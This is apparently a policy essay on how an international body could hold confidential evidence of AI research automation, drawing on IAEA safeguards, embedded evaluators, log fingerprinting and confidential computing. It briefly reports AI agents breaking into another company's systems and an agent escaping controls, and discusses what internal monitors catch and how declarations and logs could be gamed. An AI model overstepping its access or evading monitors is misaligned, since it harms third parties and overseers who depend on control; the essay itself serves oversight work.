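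The Agency's agreement lets it tell the Board only what is necessary, and the Board could decide that it needs only the total amount of uranium and an assurance that inspectors have seen it, not its location. The sponsors of the resolution would probably object that they need the location to judge whether the uranium is secure. Iran has also given little sign of wanting such a compromise. In February 2026 the Agency offered to go through the design of the new Isfahan plant at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran or elsewhere, so that the first step need not take place at the plant. By June it still had not seen the design.

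Iran might refuse simply because uncertainty about the stockpile gives it leverage in negotiations. If it has moved some of the uranium, a truthful report would also reveal that. A state that fears an attack and a state that is hiding a weapons option would both refuse. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Russian news site The Insider. Withdrawal would threaten the legal basis for inspections, and better information security at the IAEA would not prevent it.

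### What one extreme case can show

No other state has followed Iran. The clearest comparison is in how states report new plants. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a state must describe a new plant to the Agency as soon as it decides to build it. The older rule required the design only about six months before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in 2021, and the Agency says Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply it. Other governments with valuable designs to protect have kept handing them over years in advance, through two decades of news coverage about leaked reports.

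Other states may keep cooperating for reasons besides trust. They are legally bound to declare, most have no enemy likely to bomb them, and refusing would bring suspicion and perhaps sanctions. Their experience of the Agency's secrecy also differs from Iran's. The Director General doesn't send the Board quarterly reports about a Belgian fuel plant, for example, so hundreds of diplomats don't receive details they could leak. These states' continued cooperation is good evidence that ordinary declarations feel safe enough, but weak evidence of what would happen to a file once the Board took an interest in it.

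Iraq is a closer parallel. It was under safeguards when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and it kept admitting inspectors afterwards, but it also built a secret weapons programme that they missed for a decade. An attacked state can therefore withdraw its trust while keeping its declared sites open, and inspection statistics would not show the change.

Iran had complained of leaks for twenty years before June 2025 and still let inspectors into its declared plants, so leaks alone did not lead it to shut them out. Nobody can tell whether Iran would have let inspectors back in after the bombing if it had trusted the IAEA to keep its secrets.

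## What evidence of automated AI research would need a confidential holder?

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do instead of people. This work includes choosing what to study, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Agents now do much of it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. An agent is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task, such as writing and testing software, without a person directing each step.

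Full automation would mean an AI system building its own successor without human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. Each generation might then produce the next one sooner, and a new model could gain dangerous abilities before governments had dealt with those of its predecessor. Faster research could also bring better medicines and defences, and it is unclear whether the benefits or the dangers would come first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the process was starting across the industry and could, if left unchecked, advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. He sees evidence that most of his readers can't, but he also has a commercial interest in how powerful Anthropic's products seem.

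Governments would want the evidence as a warning of an extreme acceleration in AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such an acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Existing tests of AI models don't establish whether one is coming, and nearly all the useful information comes from what companies choose to release.

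Rival developers have a different reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among them that AI might soon have to slow down, but no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. A company also can't tell from outside whether its rivals have slowed down. The companies can't simply swap records, because those contain the secrets they compete on, and sharing plans might also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

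### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Public tests show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up work at the company that built it. Anthropic made this point in *When AI builds itself*, and in September 2026 it published its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

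By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic got the figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. A second model guards against some errors, but two versions of Claude may well overlook the same things. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, though it isn't obvious in which direction, because a high figure impresses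 investors while a low one reassures regulators.

Anthropic says that any frontier developer could reproduce the index and have a third party validate it (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The third party would need the 15,000 tasks and the messages behind them, which Anthropic has not published.

Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much faster research is going. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of what engineers call Amdahl's law:

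speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead made 90% of the work three times as fast, with people still closely involved, research would go 2.5 times as fast, although AI led none of it. These cases are invented, not estimates of Anthropic's pace, but they show why a government shouldn't watch only the share of work that AI leads.

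A similar gap had already appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part on automated R&D and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate R&D well before fully automating it.

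OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents had done less work than humans by this measure.

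eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night on a failed experiment still adds to the figure. OpenAI also published facts that make its progress look less dramatic. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI disclosed these limits, but it used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and outsiders can't inspect the sessions it judged.

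Dario Amodei has acknowledged that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### What stays private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The table separates the commercial harm into damage to the business and help to a rival that wants to copy a method. Its ratings are rough judgements.

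| Evidence | What it could help check | Damage to the business | Help to a copier | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Which model did the work, and when people stepped in | High | High | High |
| Computing power, by model and purpose | Whether a pause or safety pledge changed anything | High | Some | Low |
| Training methods and model designs | Why a model suddenly improved | High | Very high | Some |
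| Unreleased models and their test results | How capable the systems doing the research are | High until release | Low for results, very high for the model itself | High |
| Staff time and work records | Whether people still make the decisions | Moderate | Low | Some |

Agent logs are the most useful evidence and among the most dangerous to release. An inspector could use them to check whether a person did no more than supervise a task that Anthropic rated AL4. But the logs would also contain unreleased code and the results of failed experiments, which can save a rival months of work.

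*AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Its monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions from that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. An inspector would want to see the blocked actions, which show what agents tried to do, and a sample of the transcripts that nobody read. The same material would help an attacker, because it shows what the monitors catch and what gets past them.

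Records of computing power give away more than they seem to. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a new model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the amount of computing power that Astra-class models used in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount other models used rose by 17.2%. OpenAI added that the rise made up for about 85% of the fall. Anyone can put these three percentages together:

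0.172 × other models = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra, so other models ≈ 2.9 × Astra

Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing power in these workloads, yet the total fell by only about 2%. A rival could learn from these figures how much OpenAI was betting on its newest model, and a regulator would learn that restricting one model had mostly moved the work to others. OpenAI drew the same conclusion as the regulator would. An outside body would need facts like this to tell a real slowdown from a change of project.

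A company can also affect such figures by how it labels its work. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of its AI R&D computing power went to safety, as did about 12% of the computing power used for R&D that AI itself drove. It warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research often needs less of it. An outsider would also want to know what counted as safety, and whether other weeks looked the same.

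Training methods are the most valuable thing to copy, and copying them may harm people outside the company too. Someone could use a stolen method to build an equally capable model without the original's safeguards, so publication would not be safe even if the owner consented. The same is true of centrifuge designs, though a training method probably loses its value much sooner, because competitors tend to find similar methods themselves. An outside body could also do without training methods more easily than any other evidence. An inspector can establish who or what did the research without knowing how the resulting model works, although she might need some of the method to judge whether a sudden improvement came from automation or from one good idea.

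Unreleased models matter because they often do the research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and wants to do this kind of work, but its point about timing seems right. An outside body could keep test results and the dates of each training stage. If it also kept copies of the models, a single theft could give the thief everything the developer had built.

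Test results can also affect share prices. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and anyone who knew in advance that a model had failed a test or that its training would start late could have traded on that knowledge. An outside body would need rules against such trading as well as leaks.

Staff records can also be sensitive, though less obviously. OpenAI noticed that its researchers were asking colleagues for technical help less often in an internal channel, and took this as a sign that agents were solving their problems. Checking this claim would mean reading the messages, which contain names, complaints and half-finished ideas. A recruiter could use them to identify the most important researchers, and a hacker could use them to write a convincing phishing email.

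The most dangerous records may have little to do with automation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. An inspector with broad access might see a list of unfixed problems, and no outside body would need to take away a copy.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to a 14-day wait

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a short statement on governing superintelligence that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for AI efforts above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used their models. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical, and suggested that companies begin voluntarily before countries turned the rules into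 law. They did not explain what inspectors could do with the secrets they learned.

The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA. His advisory body on AI considered an international AI agency in its final report, in September 2024, but did not recommend creating one yet.

A more detailed plan came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Under its draft international agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans some research. Inspectors would enforce the training limits largely by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. This would expose much less than reading a company's research records, but inspectors couldn't tell from chip records alone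 whether a person or an agent designed the experiment that ran on the chips.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way for several leading developers in different countries to slow down or pause together. According to The Decoder, Amodei also proposed that month compulsory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas, including automated R&D. He based the proposal on the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before airlines may use them.

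On 28 July, employees of the companies themselves made a similar request in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped the letter get so many signatures. The signatories said such tools did not exist yet, so they were asking for someone to design a system rather than proposing one.

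In September both leading companies went further. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also said it would have to balance its own openness against security and proprietary information, but did not say who should see what it withheld.

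Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate with industry, and the United States to seek coordination with China.

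The US government chose something weaker, a single page of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Each company promises to use an external auditor or evaluator. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises and produce audits that nobody can compare. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, so an auditor could probably satisfy it without measuring how much research AI does. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means early 2027.

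Contacts with China have not extended to inspection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful once something has gone wrong, but it would not show either country how quickly the other was automating its research. China also has reason to suspect American proposals. Amodei wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut it out of global governance. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

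In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors
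- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

Critics thought this was too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence altogether.

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He may be right that two weeks would make little difference to the danger, but the promise is specific enough that we can use it to work out what checking such a promise would require.

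An outsider would need to know the day training ended, which Anthropic might dispute if it was still making small adjustments. She would also need logs showing which model each research agent used during the next 14 days. Anthropic's promise covers research on capabilities but not on safety, so she would have to read what the agents were doing to tell the two apart. A job that trains a model to find security flaws, for example, could be either. Nothing Anthropic has published so far would let her do any of this.

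### METR's desks at Anthropic

The international proposals contain little about keeping developers' secrets, and the most complete public arrangement is an agreement between Anthropic and METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. Researchers had worried that developers could control outside reviews by restricting what evaluators see and publish, so METR is allowed to publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval.

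Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the protections. The team can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture might leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic can require METR to black out passages in published reports, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Binding agreements cover the six evaluators, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to what the team learns.

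If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of information involved without revealing the content, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This rule is sensible because a company that removed an embarrassing fact on commercial grounds would risk a public complaint. But it works only if the evaluator is willing to annoy the company that gives it access. It helps that Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. However, Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement, since no law requires it.

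Most other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic has set up three tiers, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. An outside government reading one of these reports would need to know the evaluator's tier to decide how much weight to give a reassuring conclusion.

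The METR arrangement also leaves most of the evidence with the company, much as a state keeps its sealed drawings at the plant. Six people can read it on company laptops, and the public gets their conclusions. That may be enough for American readers who trust METR, but it would be less convincing to Chinese officials, who would have to rely on an American non-profit's word about an American company.

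Embedding METR's team at Anthropic also doesn't yet give rival companies a way to check on each other. OpenAI has promised to let in embedded evaluators too, and if it and Anthropic agreed to slow down, each would want to know that the other was keeping its word. Someone would have to compare the two companies' logs and computing records, using the same definitions. The limits on what METR's team can share protect Anthropic's secrets well, but if OpenAI's evaluators worked under similar limits, nobody could make that comparison.

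## Which parts of the IAEA's system would work for AI developers?

METR's six evaluators can check Anthropic, but they can't compare it with OpenAI or a Chinese developer. An international body that received and protected evidence from all these developers could make that comparison. It could use most of the IAEA's rules for staff and documents, but not its way of counting, because nobody has agreed what to count in AI research. It would also be unwise to send detailed reports to dozens of governments, as the IAEA does.

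| Feature of IAEA safeguards | Would it carry over? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty of secrecy | Yes | It should also bind the governments that read the reports |
| Minimum information | Yes, once states agree on the question | The treaty should list what the body may use information for |
| Classification at the declarer's request | Partly | The company should give a reason for each restriction |
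| Examination on the declarer's premises | Yes, and it would work better than for paper | The body should keep a digital fingerprint of every file |
| Managed access | Partly | The company should deposit the fingerprints before it knows what inspectors want to see |
| Consent to inspectors | Partly | The treaty should limit the number of refusals |
| Lifelong staff duties | Yes | Staff should also wait before joining a developer, and not trade in its shares |
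| Reports to a board of states | Not in their present form | Fewer people should read them, in wording agreed beforehand |

### Rules for staff and documents

The IAEA's duty of secrecy binds the Agency but not the governments that read its reports. This gap would matter more for AI, because a government that reads about a foreign developer may have competing developers at home. A new treaty could forbid governments to share the information with those competitors. The ban would be hard to enforce, since a company that used a leaked idea could claim to have thought of it independently. But the leak would at least breach the treaty.

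States would sign this treaty, but companies have the evidence, so each state would need a law requiring its developers to make declarations, much as the United States requires nuclear companies to report through the NRC. If a company lied, other states would want to know whether its government was involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a host government should usually notice a violation before an international body does, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. This seems a reasonable starting point, though it is harsh on a government that understands AI less well than the company does.

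The rule of minimum information depends on having an agreed question. A state can object to an IAEA request that has nothing to do with safeguarding nuclear material. An evidence holder might want to know how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, or whether people still control the work, and each question needs different records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and rate how sensitive each would be. They rate staff surveys as low and a breakdown of computing power by activity as high. Between these is the capital share:

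capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending

The measures that are safest to disclose tend to prove the least about automated research. For example, a hypothetical company that spends $6 billion of its $8 billion R&D budget on computing has a capital share of 75%, which it can report without revealing any project. But if the share was 60% a year earlier, AI might be replacing staff, or the company might just have trained a larger model or paid more for chips.

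Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could receive some measures as industry-wide totals. This would protect companies well in a large industry, but if only four or five developers reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and get a fair idea of how its rivals were doing.

Letting AI developers decide which of their information is classified as confidential would work about as badly as it does with Iran, which asked the IAEA to treat everything as confidential. A company preparing to sell shares has at least as much reason as Iran to mark every page confidential. An evidence holder could ask for a reason each time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when an American company wants to withhold a drawing.

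Keeping files at the developer's offices would work better than it does for nuclear plants. The IAEA seals a cupboard of drawings. A developer could instead compute a short code, or fingerprint, from each log on the day it creates the log, and send only the code to the evidence holder. The code reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, but if anyone later changes a single character, the log will no longer match it. A company could still delete a log, but the deletion would be obvious. The code also would not show that the log was accurate to begin with.

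The fingerprints would matter most for managed access. Giving two hours' notice is fairly safe in a centrifuge hall, but at an AI company a program could rewrite thousands of log entries in minutes. The company's own software would also control what inspectors see on the screen, so without fingerprints they could not tell an original record from one made for their visit.

Few people have the expertise to interpret such records, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to. A company could reasonably refuse an inspector who had come from its main competitor. But if China and the United States each refused all inspectors from the other country, neither government would have much reason to believe the results, so the treaty would need to limit refusals.

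An inspector who leaves will still remember what she learned, such as that an expensive experiment failed. A lifelong duty of secrecy would help only if someone could prove she had broken it. A one- or two-year ban on joining a developer would be easier to enforce. It would probably also protect AI secrets better than nuclear ones, because training methods lose their value sooner.

### What would the inspectors count?

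IAEA inspectors treat a loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as serious, as PRCP (2024), a research centre in Prague, notes in a policy brief on AI. They also have deadlines for verifying material, based on roughly how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon. The deadline for highly enriched uranium is one month. By November 2025, after five months without access to Iran's stock, the IAEA could therefore tell its Board that verification was "long overdue" without having to accuse Iran of diverting anything.

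An evidence holder would have no such amount or deadline. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy defined a threshold for automated R&D as fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it helps as much as giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Nobody can convert one threshold into the other. Both companies now publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

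The developers acknowledge the problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to agree on common indicators of progress. His colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed using perplexity along with other tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, which may be a good guide to the model's ability but does not show whether people or AI are doing the research.

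Computing power is easier to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements that would set a compute threshold, a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and check all computing above it. But PRCP points out that a "significant quantity" of computing would always be a moving target, because algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability each year:

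computing needed after t years = computing needed today × (1/2)ᵗ

A threshold that was right when states signed the treaty would be eight times too high after three years, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb does not shrink at that rate. States could revise the threshold every year, but each revision would be another negotiation between rivals.

The share of research that AI leads has a different fault as a unit of measurement. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate nearly all research tasks and still have to wait for people to do the last one, such as choosing the direction of research. Automating that task would barely change the share but could greatly speed up progress. If AI did its part instantly and people took as long as before, research would go at most 20 times as fast with 95% of the working time automated, and 100 times as fast with 99%. An inspector watching for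 large jumps in the share would miss that four-point rise. The share also gives late warning, because it measures automation that has already happened.

An inspector also could not look for something missing, as one can when a state diverts uranium and its store is 25 kilograms lighter. A spy who copies a training method leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. A thief could likewise copy all of the evidence holder's own files in an afternoon without anyone noticing, which is a strong reason for the holder to keep very little.

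### The case against a nuclear model

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis 2023), a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, makes the best-known version of the technical objection. Building a nuclear weapon requires particular materials that leave measurable traces, and states can physically prevent a bomb by controlling those materials. AI is general-purpose software that anyone can copy, and some of the models are open to everyone. It leaves no physical residue for an inspector to sample. Afina and Lewis concluded that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

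Afina and Lewis also had a political objection. Governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima, when everybody knew what the weapon did. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and they worried that the comparison was drawing attention away from existing harms, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, added that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. How AI might cause a catastrophe was much less clear than how nuclear weapons might.

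In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argued that the nuclear analogy leads people to overestimate how far governments can stop AI models from spreading.

Together, these objections are serious. An agency with no material to measure, no agreement on the danger and no way to stop copying might give the public unwarranted confidence. A government could cite a clean report even though the inspectors had no means of finding anything.

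Verification researchers have since answered part of the technical objection. Baker and colleagues point out that developing a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Code takes up almost no space, but those chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity, so inspectors can look for them. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework. As with nuclear material, inspectors would check that a developer's declarations are accurate and complete.

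This answer covers only large projects. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary users, and they accept that a leading model might be dangerous even when it runs on a small scale. Afina and Lewis are therefore still right about stolen or openly published models, but less clearly right about the research programmes of the largest developers, where automated R&D would probably matter first.

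The political objection has weakened since 2023 but hasn't gone away. OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, and in October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems with hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). But the same source quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that existing EU law is enough to deal with rogue AI, and President Trump has called the fears a hoax. States are still far from the agreement that Stewart set as a condition.

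*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that many of them do not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Some use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way of preserving American dominance. China could see an American design for an evidence holder the same way, however good the holder's secrecy rules were.

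The objections also apply more to some parts of the IAEA's system than to others. Counting uranium depends on its physics, but a rule that inspectors may not talk to the press does not. The chemical weapons inspectorate works under similar rules in a large commercial industry. The alternatives that Afina and Lewis preferred would not remove the problem of secrecy. They suggested that AI products might need something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which also has to protect companies' confidential data. Their other main model, the UN's climate panel, reviews published science, but most of the evidence on automated AI research is unpublished.

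### A declaration under IAEA-style rules

In this invented case, a developer called Larch declares that AI led 40% of its research last quarter. It has logs of 20,000 tasks and has rated 8,000 of them as AI-led. Larch's country has joined an organization that holds such evidence under the IAEA's rules and, like the IAEA, has a board of 35 states.

Larch marks the whole declaration confidential and sends a summary to its national regulator, which encrypts the summary and forwards it to the evidence holder. The logs stay at Larch's offices. The file is fairly safe so far. Larch's staff could leak it, but they could have done that even if Larch had reported nothing, and the regulator has only the summary.

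An inspector then visits. Larch hides customers' names and some of the code, and she reads 200 of the 8,000 AI-led tasks. In ten of them, a person did much more than supervise. She also has to read tasks that Larch says people led, because a developer that fears regulation would hide its automation there. Of 200 such tasks, she finds 20 that AI actually led. Her estimate is:

(8,000 × 95% + 12,000 × 10%) ÷ 20,000 = 44%

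With samples of this size, the true share is probably between 41% and 47%, so Larch's declared 40% is slightly too low. But these percentages count every task equally. If the AI-led tasks would take a person two hours on average and the others six, Larch could weight its own ratings by hours and declare 18%. Both figures are honest unless the treaty specifies whether to measure the share in tasks or hours.

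The inspector has now seen which of Larch's experiments failed and which agents did the work, so she knows more about its research than anyone else outside Larch. She could leak these details, which would be more valuable than the summary, but she has signed a lifelong commitment to secrecy and would be one of a handful of suspects.

The file is at much greater risk when the head of the evidence holder reports to the board. A figure of 44% alone would raise questions, so the head explains that the share was 31% the quarter before, that the rise began in the week when an unreleased model started designing experiments, and that Larch then moved a fifth of its computing power to that model. These details make the finding convincing, but a competitor would also learn from them that automated experiment design works and is worth a large investment.

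If the evidence holder distributed its reports as the IAEA does, every member state's mission could read them, and a news agency might well have a report the same day. Investors would then trade on it. Even without a press leak, a government that hosts a competing developer would receive the report officially and could describe it to that developer. That probably would not violate the IAEA's rules.

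### The same declaration with fewer readers

The second version uses the same logs from Larch but different rules. Before the quarter begins, the member states agree on the unit, on four bands (below 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, and above 75%) and on the exact sentences a report may contain, including one for the band and one for whether the evidence holder could check the declaration. A program on Larch's own machines works out the result from the logs, so the evidence holder receives the result but not the underlying records. The report goes to seven named people.

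The report on Larch now says that AI led between 25% and 50% of its research. Larch's figure of 40% and the inspector's 44% both fall in that band, so her correction would not change the report. A competitor reading the report would learn nothing about experiment design. The head of the evidence holder could not add detail to persuade a sceptical government, or remove it to please Larch, because everyone agreed on the wording before they knew whom it would embarrass.

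If each reader had a 0.5% chance of leaking a given report, the invented figure used earlier for the IAEA's reports, it would leak about 3% of the time with seven readers and more than 99% of the time with a thousand. The real risk with seven would be higher, since they would probably come from the countries with the most at stake. The agreed wording is therefore a more important protection than the small number of readers, because it limits the damage when one of them leaks the report.

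Bands have their own faults. A developer at 26% looks the same as one at 49%, while a rise from 49% to 51% looks like a large one. Larch could also delay a few projects to stay below a boundary. The member states could keep the boundaries secret from developers, but the developers would soon guess them from their own results.

Secrecy also conflicts with the need to report, and no wording removes the conflict. If the next report said that Larch was above 75%, governments would ask which model was responsible and whether people still controlled it. Larch would have the most to lose from an answer just when others most needed one. The IAEA leaves decisions about how much to disclose to its Director General and Board, which is partly why Iran has argued with them for twenty years. An evidence holder could decide in advance who may order more disclosure, on what grounds, and how much. For instance,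 five of the seven readers might be able to release the facts relevant to one specific danger. The holder could also set different rules for incidents and methods. The 400 scientists want a registry of serious security incidents that eventually becomes public, and it is usually possible to disclose that an agent escaped its controls without revealing how to build it.

### How a computer could act as the barrier

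The information barrier designed for warhead plutonium measured a secret object and showed the inspector only coloured lamps. A feature of some modern chips called Confidential Computing could do something similar with Larch's logs. From the description by Baker and colleagues, the check would work like this:

1. Larch and the evidence holder read the program's code and agree to use it.
2. Larch encrypts the logs so that only this program, running on particular chips, can open them. The evidence holder can add its own test material in the same way, without showing it to Larch.
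3. The program rates the tasks and works out the band. The chip is meant to stop everyone, including the owner of the machine, from seeing or changing the work in progress.
4. The chip adds a digital signature to the result, as proof that the agreed program produced it.

The UK's AI Security Institute tried a version of the method in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

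If Larch sees the test material in advance, it can prepare for it, which worries the other side. Larch's own worry is that tests it hasn't seen might extract more than they should. Baker and colleagues answer that Larch can limit the output, for example to "pass" or "fail". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could also guide evaders, so publishing the methods carries a risk too.

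An evidence holder that could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions would soon have Larch's exact figure. Each question can halve the range of possible values, so seven are enough to find a share to within one percentage point, because 2⁷ is 128. The agreement therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

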